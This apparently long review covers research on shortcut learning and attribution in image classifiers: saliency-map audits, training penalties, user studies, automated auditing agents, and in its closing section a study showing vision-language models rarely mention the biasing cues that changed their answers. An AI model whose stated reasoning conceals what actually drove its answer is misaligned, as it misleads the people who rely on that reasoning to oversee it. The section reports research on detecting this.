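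*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* describes another way to audit a whole dataset of maps, by looking for regions where attribution is linked to a sensitive attribute. These regions can indicate where a cue is, but someone has to choose the attribute.

### The map, the model or the mask

A low score can mean that the network relies on the wrong thing, that the map misrepresents a sound network, or that the mask leaves out something useful. Averaging over thousands of pictures removes occasional errors in the maps, but not errors that recur in every picture, such as a tendency to highlight bright edges.

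Deciding between these possibilities requires changing the pictures. Dembinsky and colleagues, who put clothing on photographic backgrounds, measured accuracy on two kinds of altered picture, one with only the garment and one with only the cue:

foreground preference = accuracy with only the garment − accuracy with only the cue

A network that gets 80% right from the garment and 30% from the cue has a preference of +50 points. The second measurement requires knowing the cue, but an inspector who doesn't know it could still make the first, which requires only human masks. If accuracy stays high when everything outside the masks is blank, the network can classify from the object alone, and a map that marks only the background is suspect. The network may still follow the cue when one is present, as with the birds and dogs. If accuracy falls sharply, either the network needed the background or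 the cut-out pictures were too unfamiliar.

Human masks cannot replace this kind of check. In *Grounding Image Composition with Label-Conditioned Visual Evidence* (2026), deleting the regions that a majority of annotators agreed on affected a classifier much more than deleting random regions of the same size, so people had marked something the classifier used. However, masks that covered too much could have an even larger effect, although they matched the human masks less well.

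### Training networks to match the masks

If a map is in the wrong place, a developer might train the network until the map moves. Ross and colleagues designed Decoy MNIST mainly to test this idea. They added a penalty to the usual training objective:

loss = label error + λ₁ · Σ (A · gradient)² + λ₂ · Σ (weight)²

Here A is 1 for pixels that the network should ignore and 0 elsewhere, and the gradient measures how the log probabilities of the classes change with each pixel. The last term is a standard penalty on large weights. With λ₁ = 1,000, a gradient of 0.1 at a swatch pixel adds 10 to the loss, while the same gradient on the digit adds nothing. When A marked the swatches, accuracy on images with random swatches rose from 55% to the level of a network trained on ordinary digits. So the network's behaviour changed as well as its maps, but the developers had to know where the swatches were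 to define A.

Ross and colleagues also tried a version without that knowledge. They trained a network, found the pixels with the largest gradients, and trained a second network with a penalty on those pixels. On Decoy MNIST, the second network already recovered the ordinary accuracy. After further rounds, some gradients returned to the swatches. The researchers leave it to an expert to decide which of the networks is right for good reasons.

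Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, doubt that such penalties work in general. The label error and the penalty can pull the weights in opposite directions, and the penalty relies on saliency maps, which may not reflect what the network does. Their own method uses masks without any saliency map. It alternates between two steps:

1. The whole network learns from the labels as usual.
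2. The network processes a copy of the picture that shows only the masked part. An extra layer then learns to make the features of the full picture resemble those of the copy.

Their masks mark a small part of the picture that is enough to identify the class, such as the beak that distinguishes two species of blue bird. To test the method, they injected squares whose position or colour predicted the class, then measured accuracy on pictures without squares. Their networks were the most accurate for every dataset and training-set size they tried.

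They also tested whether networks had learned the intended rule, using drawings of foxes with triangular heads and cats with round ones. After training on 100 drawings, the networks classified bare triangles and circles with 81.3% accuracy using the new method, 62.3% using labels alone and 60.6% using the gradient penalty. The advantage disappeared with 1,000 drawings of which only a tenth showed one of the animals. The comparison may also disadvantage the gradient penalty, because Ross and colleagues had marked the cue, whereas these masks marked the right feature.

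A high overlap after training is weaker evidence. Hundal, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *CAMAL*, train networks to raise the average Grad-CAM value inside the human mask, α, and lower the average outside it, β:

loss = label error + λ(β − α)

For a ResNet-18 on photographs of pets, the IoU with the masks was 67.1%, compared with 2.5% when training used regions that CLIP located. Accuracy was similar or better, and the highlighted regions had more influence on the output. But the loss rewards overlap between Grad-CAM and the masks, so a high overlap is expected. Without an injected cue, it is hard to know whether these networks would ignore a misleading square.

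Dembinsky and colleagues did inject cues, and their results explain why penalising the maps helped so little. Their most effective method, training on the garment alone, worked best for squares and for backgrounds that strongly predicted the garment, because the mask removed those cues. It worked less well for a colour cast, which also tints the garment. Penalties on gradient maps moved other gradient-based maps onto the garment, but had a weaker and less consistent effect on LIME and SHAP.

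In one case, where the square had matched the garment in 95% of the training pictures, combining all the training methods improved nearly every measure. The network became more accurate when the squares were random, it relied more on the garment and less on the square, and its maps shifted onto the garment. But when the researchers removed pixels in the order that the maps ranked them, the maps predicted the network's behaviour less well than before. Dembinsky and colleagues think that training had changed the maps more than it had changed the network, which was still sensitive to the square. The original maps had been correct to mark the square, because the original network relied on it.

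## Two invented animals: whether people find the cue

A map that marks the cue is useful only if the person reading it draws the right conclusion. *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) tested this by asking people which attributes of a picture a network used. The study also compared whether explanations helped more than seeing pictures alongside the network's outputs.

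### Peeky and Stretchy

The pictures come from Two4Two, a program that draws two block animals called Peeky and Stretchy. Each has four blocks for the spine and four for the legs. One pair of legs is always extended, and the other pair sits further in on a Peeky and further out on a Stretchy. A number from 0 to 1 sets the position of this second pair. The program also controls the colours of the animal and the background, the shape of the blocks (from cubes to spheres) and the animal's posture.

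People have no prior ideas about how to recognise a Peeky, so they all start from the same point, and they can learn the task in a few minutes. Schuessler, Weiß and Sixt (2021) point out in *Two4Two* that photographs don't give participants this equal start. In one earlier study, some participants evidently knew more about horse riding than others, because they began to reason about particular pieces of riding equipment. Medical images require experts, who are hard to recruit. BAM's pasted pictures are also poorly suited to such studies, because a dog in a bamboo forest looks odd enough to make people suspect the background.

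Sixt and colleagues injected two cues, colour and block shape. Leg positions between 0.48 and 0.52 are equally likely for both animals, and in this range Stretchies were more often red and Peekies more often blue, so colour helps predict the label when leg position doesn't. Outside this range the colours gradually became random, which makes the pattern hard to see. Block shape was random near the middle of the leg-position scale, but clear Peekies had mostly cubic blocks and clear Stretchies had mostly round ones. Shape therefore predicts the label overall but adds no information beyond leg position. Background and posture were unrelated to the label.

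### Changing one attribute at a time

The program generates each picture from a list of settings, so the researchers could produce the same scene twice with only one attribute changed. They then compared the network's logits for the two pictures. A logit is the raw score whose sign determines which of the two animals the network predicts.

| Attribute changed | Predictions that flipped | Median change in logit | R² |
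|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | 41.7% | 2.493 | 0.933 |
| Animal colour | 7.1% | 0.886 | 0.751 |
| Block shape | 3.9% | 0.577 | 0.307 |
| Bending | 3.6% | 0.605 | 0.000 |
| Background | 2.6% | 0.523 | 0.006 |

The low figure for colour makes sense because colour adds information only when the legs are ambiguous. If leg positions are evenly spread within each animal's range, about 8% of pictures are ambiguous, and a network that used only the legs could reach about 96% accuracy. The actual network reached 96.7%.

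R² separates block shape from bending, which the network had no reason to use, whereas the flips alone hardly do. R² is the share of the variation in the logit changes that a straight-line fit to the attribute changes explains. If making an animal redder always pushed the logit towards Stretchy in proportion to the change in colour, R² would be 1. If changing the background raised the logit as often as it lowered it, R² would be close to 0, even though some predictions flipped.

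Sixt and colleagues therefore counted legs, colour and shape as relevant, and background and posture as irrelevant. Counting shape as relevant is doubtful, because changing it moved the logit slightly less than bending the spine did. R² could also miss a nonlinear effect. For example, if bending the spine in either direction lowered the network's confidence, the two effects could cancel out in the fit.

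### Sorted images, counterfactuals and concepts

Each participant saw one of three displays, all based on the same network and the same number of images. The baseline was the simplest, a grid of 50 images sorted by logit into five columns, from "very certain" Peeky through "unsure" to "very certain" Stretchy. It contained no explanation beyond the network's output.

The second display showed counterfactual images. The classifier was an invertible network, which keeps all the information in a picture and so can run backwards from features to pixels. Let φ be the network, z the features of picture x, and w and b the weights and offset of the final linear classifier:

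z = φ(x)

logit = w · z + b

Adding a multiple α of w to the features changes the logit by a known amount, and the inverse network draws the corresponding picture:

x̃ = φ⁻¹(z + αw)

change in logit = α (w · w)

Suppose there are two features, with w = (1, 2), b = 0 and z = (3, −1). The logit is 3 − 2 = 1. With α = −0.4, the features become (2.6, −1.8) and the logit becomes −1, so the new picture belongs to the other class. Participants saw rows of such pictures, in which one animal gradually changed from Peeky to Stretchy.

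For the third display, the researchers used matrix factorisation to split one layer's activations into recurring patterns, which served as automatically found concepts. They extracted ten and kept the five that correlated most with the logit, though the correlations were only 0.21 to 0.34. Participants saw example pictures with the region for each concept highlighted.

All participants had academic degrees. They watched three tutorial videos, had to pass comprehension tests, and earned a bonus for each correct answer. They marked each of five attributes as relevant or irrelevant to the network and wrote down why.

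In a preliminary study, researchers showed 50 people the sorted images to check that the task was hard enough for an explanation to help. Of the 43 whose answers the researchers kept, 86% recognised that the legs mattered but only 49% recognised that colour did. The main study had 240 participants, and 192 remained after the researchers excluded people for copied answers or serious misunderstandings. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in the main study.

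| Attribute (correct answer) | Sorted images, 71 people | Counterfactuals, 62 people | Concepts, 59 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legs (relevant) | 85.9 | 100.0 | 45.8 |
| Colour (relevant) | 59.2 | 82.3 | 32.2 |
| Block shape (relevant) | 93.0 | 90.3 | 32.2 |
| Background (irrelevant) | 95.8 | 79.0 | 18.6 |
| Posture (irrelevant) | 70.4 | 71.0 | 32.2 |
| All five | 80.8 | 84.5 | 32.2 |

### Why the concepts misled people

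About 81% of the participants who saw the concepts thought that the background mattered, and 68% thought that colour did not. Guessing would give 50%, so the concepts swayed their answers.

Participants' written answers suggest that one reason for this result is that many expected a relevant feature to be highlighted completely and every time. One participant rejected the legs as relevant because the highlighting always covered at least the whole animal. Colour, block shape and leg position share the same pixels, so highlighting a region doesn't show which of them matters. The result may also reflect the particular concepts, which correlated only weakly with the output.

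### What the counterfactuals added

Counterfactuals and sorted images did not differ significantly overall. Counterfactuals helped people recognise the roles of the legs and colour, but false alarms about the background rose from 4% to 21%. The researchers had not planned these comparisons of single attributes, though they corrected for the number of tests.

The false alarms arose because the backgrounds in the counterfactuals changed slightly. Of the 21 participants who mentioned this change, 12 concluded that the background mattered and 9 thought the change was too small to matter. Sixt and colleagues trained a second network to estimate the attributes from the images. By its estimates, leg position changed by an average of 0.662 over a row of counterfactuals, block shape by 0.624, colour by 0.440 and background by 0.045.

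In these figures, shape changed more than colour, although the network relied more on colour. A person who judged reliance by the amount of visible change would therefore rank the two cues in the wrong order. The study could not detect this mistake from its accuracy scores because participants only chose between "relevant" and "irrelevant".

The sorted images have a different weakness. In the training data, animals with outward legs usually had round blocks, so a network that used only the legs would still put most round-blocked animals on the Stretchy side of the grid. Participants would probably then wrongly call shape relevant. The 93% for shape may partly reflect this correlation in the pictures, which people would have reported for any accurate network. Showing the same pictures with a clean model, trained on animals without the shape cue, would have tested this.

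Colour was harder to find partly because of how people reasoned. Many expected a relevant attribute to match the output in every picture, so they dismissed colour after seeing a few blue Stretchies. Most of them missed the colour cue. Others looked for a tendency, which helped them cope with the exceptions.

Counterfactuals look better when compared with saliency maps. The 2026 review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment with 118 non-experts in which counterfactual images beat LIME and layer-wise relevance propagation on understanding, trust and satisfaction. This is compatible with the Two4Two result, because that study compared counterfactuals with a well-organised set of ordinary pictures.

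In all three Two4Two displays, the questions named the attributes, which reminded people to consider colour even if they would never have thought of it. The scores therefore probably overstate how many people would find the cue unprompted. Participants in the user study in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) get even more help. They read about a model that learned to associate wolves with snow, then inspect the concepts that two interpretable classifiers use and mark those that seem irrelevant. This tests whether people who have been warned can recognise a bad concept in a list. *DEXTER* (2025) asked 100 people how well generated pictures matched a classifier's attention, which they could answer without discovering any of its faults.

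### Approving a model despite a known bias

Earlier studies had asked participants whether a network was fit for use. Sixt and colleagues did not, because participants in their pilot studies had judged a model fit for deployment even when they knew it was biased. The paper does not report how many did so.

This remark makes the earlier studies that relied on such ratings harder to interpret, including the blinded study with dog breeds. Someone might rate a cued network highly because they missed the cue, or because they saw it and still thought the network was accurate enough. An average rating doesn't separate these cases, but participants' written reasons help to do so.

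Ratings can also rise when an explanation contains nothing useful. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, gave 83 people a model that supposedly predicted who would pass the bar exam. It predicted failure for every Black man and success for everyone else. All participants saw the same eight candidates and predictions, but some also saw accurate but irrelevant details such as overall accuracy figures, charts of the candidate's scores and profiles of similar candidates.

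People who saw all the details agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the rest. Their average trust score was 25.3, compared with 16.8 for people who saw only the basic information. Adding details raised the model's rating for racial fairness from 3.9 to 4.8 out of 7. No participant fully worked out the rule. The data were tables rather than images, but the finding is relevant to any study that treats trust as a sign of understanding.

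*Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) reports a similar gap between trust and the model's actual behaviour. Charts that people understood better could make them see more bias and trust the model less. Trust could also rise when a design made the bias less noticeable, even though the bias had not changed.

People may not change their decisions even when an explanation clearly highlights an irrelevant feature. University of Michigan IHPI's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes an experiment in which a deliberately biased model lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. The explanations highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80, but did not help the clinicians recover the lost accuracy.

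### Predicting the classifier's answers

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) measured understanding by having participants study a classifier's answers and then predict its answers to new pictures, rather than by using ratings or lists of attributes. Across three separate experiments, 1,150 people took part through Amazon Mechanical Turk.

The first experiment reused the wolf and husky example with a biased background. In each of three sessions, participants saw five pictures with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new ones. One group trained without explanations, and six groups trained with different saliency methods. A control group saw maps of visually striking areas, made without using the classifier. Half of the classifier's answers were wrong, so a participant who always named the correct animal would score 50%.

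The researchers hid the maps during the test because a map could give away the answer, for instance by marking the left side for "wolf" and the right for "husky". People could then have made perfect predictions without any understanding.

They divided each group's accuracy by that of the group without explanations:

utility after a session = accuracy with explanations / accuracy without explanations

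In the second session, people who had trained with Grad-CAM predicted 85.7% of answers correctly, compared with 66.2% for those without maps, a ratio of 1.29. Over all three sessions, the combined score was 1.34.

The second experiment used leaves from two plant families that people cannot tell apart by outline. The third used photographs of kit foxes and red foxes, which a standard ResNet-50 often confused. The table gives the combined utility scores, with an asterisk where a saliency method was significantly better than no explanation.

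| Display during training | Wolves and huskies | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map that ignores the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Occlusion (hiding one patch at a time) | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |

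The wolf result is better evidence for saliency maps than the 2016 study is. The maps that ignored the classifier did not help, so the benefit did not come just from having something extra to look at. Participants needed to use the background to predict the answers, although the test did not ask them to name it as the cue.

The best method depended on the size of the feature. Grad-CAM's coarse maps suited a snowy background but blurred the veins and edges of a leaf. The plain gradient showed the veins and edges well but broke large areas into scattered dots. SmoothGrad helped in both cases.

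No method helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that a map can show which part of an image the classifier uses but not what it detects there. Knowing that the ears matter is little help without knowing whether pointed or rounded ears lead to "kit fox". To test this idea, they measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked. The scores for the foxes ranged from 0.378 to 0.410, higher than most scores in the other experiments.

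The proposed explanation is plausible, but similarity alone cannot account for the failures. Integrated Gradients scored 0.411 on the leaves, slightly higher than any method scored on the foxes, and still helped people. The foxes also came from a network with no injected cue, so nobody knew what a participant should have learned from the maps.

### Overlap scores and human performance

If people are the intended users, a method that scores better in an automatic test should help them more. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) tested this for scores based on boxes people had drawn around objects. Participants saw a photograph, the classifier's label and its confidence, and decided whether the label was right. Some also saw a saliency map or the three most similar training pictures with that label.

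For Grad-CAM on ImageNet photographs, the correlation between people's accuracy and a map's IoU with the box was 0.22. In a straight-line fit, IoU would account for only about 5% of the variation in accuracy. The correlation between accuracy and the pointing game score was 0.21. For Grad-CAM on dog breeds, and for a second saliency method on both collections, the correlations between accuracy and all the overlap scores were between −0.12 and 0.07.

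People could often recognise the object themselves, so they could still answer correctly when the map was badly placed. The overlap scores measured plausibility. Their weak correlations are a good reason not to choose a method by its overlap with objects, but they do not show that overlap with a known cue region is equally uninformative. Testing that would require a task in which participants look for a cue.

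On ImageNet, people did better with similar training pictures than with saliency maps. When photographs altered to fool the classifier were included, people were right 76.1% of the time with similar pictures, 72.6% with Grad-CAM and 72.4% with only the label and confidence. They were right 72.1% of the time with a map from a program that finds conspicuous objects without using the classifier. On dog breeds, however, similar pictures lowered accuracy from 61.7% to 57.2%, probably because people could not see the differences between the breeds. Saliency maps also added little in a study of 35 neurosurgeons described in the medical imaging review. The neurosurgeons' accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw a model's predictions. Adding SmoothGrad maps raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not significant.

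Colin and colleagues compared their utility scores with the deletion test, which hides the pixels a map marks as important. The methods that did best on this test were often among the least useful to people. But the test is imperfect, and the methods also differed in how their maps looked, so the result does not establish that a more faithful map helps people less.

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separated the correctness of explanations from their appearance in an experiment with 200 people. They simulated a classifier of time series (curves of values over time), so they knew which stretch of each curve decided the answer. The highlighted stretch overlapped with the correct one by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the group. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the classifier's answers for another 20 with the highlighting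 still shown.

Participants predicted worse when the highlighting was 70% or 55% correct than when it was 100% correct, but no worse at 55% than at 70%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Correctness therefore affects how well people predict, though a small improvement in an overlap score may not. Even with perfect highlighting, only some participants predicted well above chance.

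People's ratings of their own understanding matched their performance only in the group with fully correct explanations. Some participants predicted the classifier's answers accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what it used. In an audit, such a person could anticipate the mistakes of a model that relies on a cue and still tell the developers to remove the wrong feature.

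## Explanations in words: probing agents and stated reasoning

A sentence such as "the detector relies on a man wearing the suit" identifies what a classifier detects, which the saliency maps in the fox experiment could not do. Such a sentence can still be plausible without being faithful, so researchers have begun to test verbal explanations against known cues as well. Some of these explanations come from a separate program that experiments on the classifier, and others from the model itself, which writes out its reasoning as it answers.

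### An agent that runs its own experiments

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) presents SAIA, a language model that experiments on an image model and then describes in a sentence what the image model relies on. The language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 2024, writes short Python programs that can send pictures to the image model and read its scores, fetch the ImageNet photographs with the highest scores, generate pictures from a description, edit existing pictures, and summarise what several pictures have in common. SAIA does not need the image model's weights.

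Each conclusion has to pass a check on new pictures. A second copy of the language model writes descriptions of twenty pictures of the object: ten with the attribute, which should score high if the conclusion is true, and ten without it, which should score low. An image generator draws the pictures and the image model scores them. The run ends if the two groups' average scores are far enough apart. Otherwise, SAIA receives the pictures and scores and starts another round, up to a limit of ten. Most runs end after two to four rounds, and a run of ten rounds costs about $3.

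A conference poster by Li and colleagues shows one run on a suit detector, with a few scores from each step.

1. SAIA fetches the photographs with the highest suit scores (0.82, 0.79 and 0.75).
2. It tests black suits, which score 0.75, 0.63 and 0.22.
3. It tests suits in corporate settings, which score 0.83, 0.39 and 0.76, and concludes that the detector relies on corporate settings.
4. The check fails. Some suits in corporate settings score low, and some in other settings score high.
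5. SAIA looks at the pictures from the check and forms new hypotheses. Suits seen at a 45-degree angle score 0.65, 0.63 and 0.35. A comparison of male and female wearers gives 0.6, 0.34 and 0.35.
6. SAIA now concludes that the detector relies on a male wearer. In the second check, the pictures that should score high get 0.75, 0.65 and 0.72, and those that should score low get 0.27, 0.19 and 0.17. The run ends.

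SAIA settled on corporate settings in step 3, although the scores for them were already mixed. Without the check, it would have reported a plausible but wrong answer.

### A cue injected by a wrapper

Li and colleagues tested SAIA on 130 detectors, each of which depends on an attribute they chose. There are 18 types of dependency: five colours, two materials, six settings, the state of the object (such as an open umbrella), and the presence of a woman, a man, a young person or an old person.

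They trained no network on cued images. Instead, they put a wrapper around two existing models. Grounding DINO, which finds objects named in a text, looks for the object and gives it a score, O. A second model then checks for the attribute. This is usually SigLIP, which measures how well a picture matches a phrase such as "a red bus". For age and gender it is FairFace, a face classifier. The wrapper combines the results as follows:

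- object missing: score = a random number between 0 and 0.1
- object and attribute present: score = O
- object present, attribute missing: score = (1 − α) · O

The paper is ambiguous about α. It describes α as the factor that multiplies the score, but also states that a higher α means stronger reliance. Multiplying by 0.9, the paper's strong setting, would hardly change the score. An appendix treats α = 1 as no discount but values above 0.5 as a severe one. The formula with 1 − α comes from the poster and fits the use of 0.9 as the strong setting.

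Suppose a bird detector depends on beaches, and Grounding DINO gives a bird a score of 0.8 wherever it is.

| Picture | α = 0.5 | α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Bird on a beach | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Bird in a forest | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Beach without a bird | 0 to 0.1 | 0 to 0.1 |

At α = 0.9, the bird in the forest scores within the range for pictures without a bird. The strong setting is therefore an extreme case in which the detector practically fails to find the object without the attribute.

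### How well SAIA found the cues

The main measure, predictiveness, resembles SAIA's own check. A generator draws ten pictures that should score high according to the description and ten that should score low. A threshold then divides the detector's actual scores into high and low. Predictiveness is the share of the twenty pictures that score as the description predicts. If nine of the first ten score high and seven of the second ten score low, predictiveness is 16/20, or 0.8.

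Average predictiveness rose over the rounds at both settings and approached that of the true description. It was lower at α = 0.5 throughout and took more rounds to level off. SAIA also did better than three alternatives: one that describes the highest-scoring photographs once, without experiments; MAIA, which experiments but does not check and revise its conclusion; and one that runs ten such agents and keeps the description with the highest predictiveness.

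The score rises over the rounds partly because SAIA continues until a very similar score is high enough. Comparing SAIA with the group of ten agents partly addresses this objection, since that group also selects by predictiveness and still did worse. A separate comparison avoids the problem by having GPT-4 read the true description and two candidates, then choose the candidate closer in meaning. At α = 0.9, GPT-4 preferred SAIA's description 59% to 62% of the time, depending on the alternative, where 50% would be a tie. This lead is real but modest, and the comparison does not measure how often SAIA's description was right.

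Ten more detectors each depended on two attributes, such as a wooden bench and a beach. Five required both attributes, and the other five required either one.

| Agent and rule | Found neither | Found one | Found both |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAIA, both required | 0% | 20% | 80% |
| MAIA, both required | 20% | 80% | 0% |
| SAIA, either enough | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| MAIA, either enough | 60% | 40% | 0% |

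Each row has five detectors, so 80% means four and 20% means one. Saliency maps also did worse when several objects interacted, but for SAIA the kind of interaction matters. Li and colleagues suggest that under the "either" rule, SAIA stops too early, after finding one attribute. That could explain only one of its four failures, because in the other three it found neither. A likelier reason is that the attributes can replace each other, which also makes tests that remove one part of a picture at a time fail. For example, moving a wooden bench off the beach leaves its score unchanged. SAIA's answer for the bench detector was "traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings", which comes close to wood but doesn't mention it.

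### Does a wrapper stand in for a learned bias?

A wrapper follows a known rule, as does the colour-counting network whose weights Zhang and colleagues set by hand. Experimenters can also adjust the strength of the wrapper's rule. For an agent that sees only pictures and scores, it doesn't matter whether the score comes from one trained network or from two models and a switch.

The scores may still behave differently, because the wrapper's switch is either on or off, while a trained network usually responds by degrees and mixes the cue with other features. The ground truth also depends on SigLIP. If SigLIP classifies any pale, sandy ground as a beach, then "pale ground" describes the detector more accurately than "beach", but a judge would mark it as further from the truth. Every cue must also be something that SigLIP can match to a phrase or that FairFace can predict from a face. Such cues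 are easy to name, which favors methods that answer in words. The benchmark includes nothing like the faint blur that TCAV failed to detect in X-rays.

Wrappers also make it hard to compare against some saliency methods. A small change to a pixel almost never flips the switch, so the gradient of the final score reflects only the object detector. A gradient map would miss the beach even though the beach can change the score tenfold.

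SAIA's results on two ordinary models are some evidence that it can find learned dependencies. Its conclusions were that CLIP recognises teachers by classroom settings and that YOLOv8, a detector used for driving scenes, recognises pedestrians by street crossings. Li and colleagues then selected real photographs with and without each attribute. For pedestrians, the average score was 0.49 with the attribute and 0.07 without it. For wine glasses in CLIP, the scores were only 0.21 and 0.20, compared with 0.27 and 0.21 for generated pictures. The selected photographs also differ in other ways, such as how large the pedestrian appears. And a classroom is a fair clue that someone is a teacher, so a model that is correctly found to rely on it may not need fixing.

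### What the agent expects to find

Thirty of the 130 detectors reverse a common association. For example, one responds more to ties on women than on men, and another responds more to laptops with old people than with young people. SAIA's descriptions of these detectors were less predictive than its descriptions of the stereotypical ones, though they also improved over the rounds. Li and colleagues attribute this to the language model's prior assumptions, which can limit the hypotheses it tests and bias it toward evidence that fits those assumptions.

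The image generator is also biased. When asked for "a person wearing a tie", it almost always drew a man. To study the effect of this bias, Li and colleagues took a tie detector that depends on the wearer being a man and replaced "a person" in SAIA's requests with "a man" in 0% to 100% of cases, and with "a woman" in the rest. SAIA found the dependency every time but needed more rounds when the generator favoured men. This makes sense, because if every tie is on a man, every tie scores high and SAIA has no evidence that gender matters. If the generator draws unusual combinations badly, a correct description may also be less predictive. SAIA handles outright failures fairly well. When the experimenters blanked half of its requests, so that it received unrelated pictures, it detected the problem in 80% of cases.

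SAIA gets some help from its instructions, which direct it to find the classifier's biases, list contextual, demographic, technical and spurious types, and give white dogs and surfboards on beaches as sample answers. The benchmark includes both white objects and beach settings. SAIA is therefore closer to the informed participants in the dog-breed study than to an engineer who does not suspect a bias.

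All 130 detectors have a cue, so the benchmark cannot measure false alarms. SAIA would probably produce some, because if no conclusion passes the check within ten rounds, it returns the one that came closest to passing. On a model without a cue, that conclusion would still be the name of a cue.

### Words that activate a class

Two related methods search for words instead of testing hypotheses. *DEXTER* starts with the phrase "a picture of a ___" and has a language model fill the blank. An image generator turns the completed phrase into an image, and the classifier scores that image for a chosen class. DEXTER then uses the gradient of the score to steer the language model towards words that raise it. This requires the classifier's weights but none of its training images.

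Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *UNBOX*, removed the need for weights. Their method sees only the classifier's output probability, s, and turns it into written advice with two quantities:

trend = s − (moving average of earlier scores)

intensity = max(0, τ − s)

If the average score so far is 0.30, the new score is 0.42 and the target τ is 0.9, the trend is +0.12 and the intensity is 0.48. The description is improving but still far from the target. A lookup table converts these values into an instruction, which one language model uses to suggest changes, and another model rewrites the description. A search can take up to 1,000 steps of about 15 seconds each, or roughly four hours per class on two high-end graphics processors.

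DEXTER and UNBOX were both tested on Waterbirds, where the classifier tends to rely on the background, and on CelebA hair colour, where blond men are rare. DEXTER found "fence", "woods", "jungle" and "backyard" for land birds, and "seas", "sea", "lake" and "harbor" for water birds. For blond hair it found "woman", "person", "head" and "girl". UNBOX found "branch" for land birds and "water" for water birds.

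To score the words, the researchers used CLIP to pick out training images that matched the words for the opposite class, such as a land bird over water. They then retrained the classifier with DRO, a method that concentrates on the group with the highest loss. With better words, CLIP should pick out the right images, and retraining should raise accuracy on the worst group.

| Method | Worst-group accuracy, Waterbirds | Worst-group accuracy, CelebA |
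|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 62.6% | 47.7% |
| DRO with the true groups | 89.9% | 90.0% |
| DRO with words from DEXTER | 90.5% | 91.3% |
| DRO with words from UNBOX | 88.6% | 90.0% |

The words clearly helped, and UNBOX did almost as well without the weights. But the scores in the table hardly distinguish good words from mediocre ones, since both methods already score about the same as the true groups. The list with the highest CelebA score includes "person" and "head", which reveal nothing about a bias. Retraining also uses the training images, so only the search for words works without data.

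### How these cues differ from injected ones

The background in Waterbirds is close to an injected cue, because researchers pasted the birds onto it. The cue in CelebA, gender, was already in the photographs, and nobody can change it in a portrait while leaving everything else the same. The evidence that the classifier relies on gender is therefore its low accuracy on the rare group, 47.7% against 94.9% overall. This gap is strong evidence that the classifier has a problem with those photographs, but it doesn't show whether the cause is gender, hair length, make-up or something else that differs between the groups.

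Some of the words found are also stronger evidence than others. If the generator draws an empty sea and the classifier labels it "water bird", the sea must have pushed the classifier towards that answer, as in the test with empty backgrounds. "Woman" is weaker evidence for hair colour, because the generator may draw many blond women. Both datasets are also famous, so a language model may have learned about their biases from its training data. A cue invented for the test, like the colours of Peeky and Stretchy, avoids that problem.

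DEXTER also includes an experiment with an injected cue. The researchers trained one classifier on balanced photographs to tell people in their twenties from people in their fifties, and another on photographs with too many young men and older women. For each class, DEXTER generated 50 pictures, captioned them and had a language model write a report on possible biases. DEXTER reported no significant bias for the balanced classifier's younger class. For the other classifier's younger class, it reported the excess of men only as a "slight focus", after skin tone and idealised facial features, which the researchers had not manipulated and which may be false alarms. Participants rated the reports at about 4 out of 5, but they already knew how the data were biased, so they could pick out the correct item from the list.

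Carnemolla and colleagues acknowledge that UNBOX, which searches through words, did poorly on howler monkeys, whose ImageNet photographs are full of dense foliage with textures that are hard to describe. It would presumably have the same difficulty with JPEG settings or a slight change in brightness.

### Asking the model for its reasons

A vision-language model takes a picture and a question and answers in text. Many of these models write step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before the answer. If that reasoning were faithful, it would mention the cue the model used, and nobody would need an outside agent to find it.

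Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, tested this with 100 questions about which of two objects is closer to the camera. They made two versions of each question. In one, a cue points to the right answer, and in the other it points to the wrong one. Some cues are in the text: a hint, asterisks around an option, or the order of the options. Others are in the picture: a hint written on the image, a thicker box around one object, or the objects' left-right position. The effect of a cue is the accuracy gap:

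accuracy gap = accuracy when the cue is right − accuracy when the cue is wrong

Suppose a model answers 85 questions correctly with the helpful cue and 60 with the misleading one, a gap of 25 points. If it answers 30 questions correctly only with the helpful cue and 5 only with the misleading one, the significance test gives (30 − 5)² / (30 + 5) ≈ 17.9, well above the 3.84 needed at the 5% level.

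The researchers presented the questions in three ways: alone, after 25 solved examples in which the cue always pointed to the right answer, and after 25 neutral examples. Where the cue had changed the model's answer from right to wrong, they used GPT-4.1 to sort the model's reasoning by whether the cue appeared as a reason for the answer, appeared but was set aside, or never appeared. Only reasoning in the first group counts as faithful.

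Most models almost never named the cue, however large its effect. The exceptions were models such as Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini, which were trained to reason by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards correct answers. These named written hints fairly often, visual cues less often, and the thicker box or the left-right position hardly ever. Examples with a consistent cue did not make them name it more often. Many cues had a large effect even without examples, so the models already had these tendencies.

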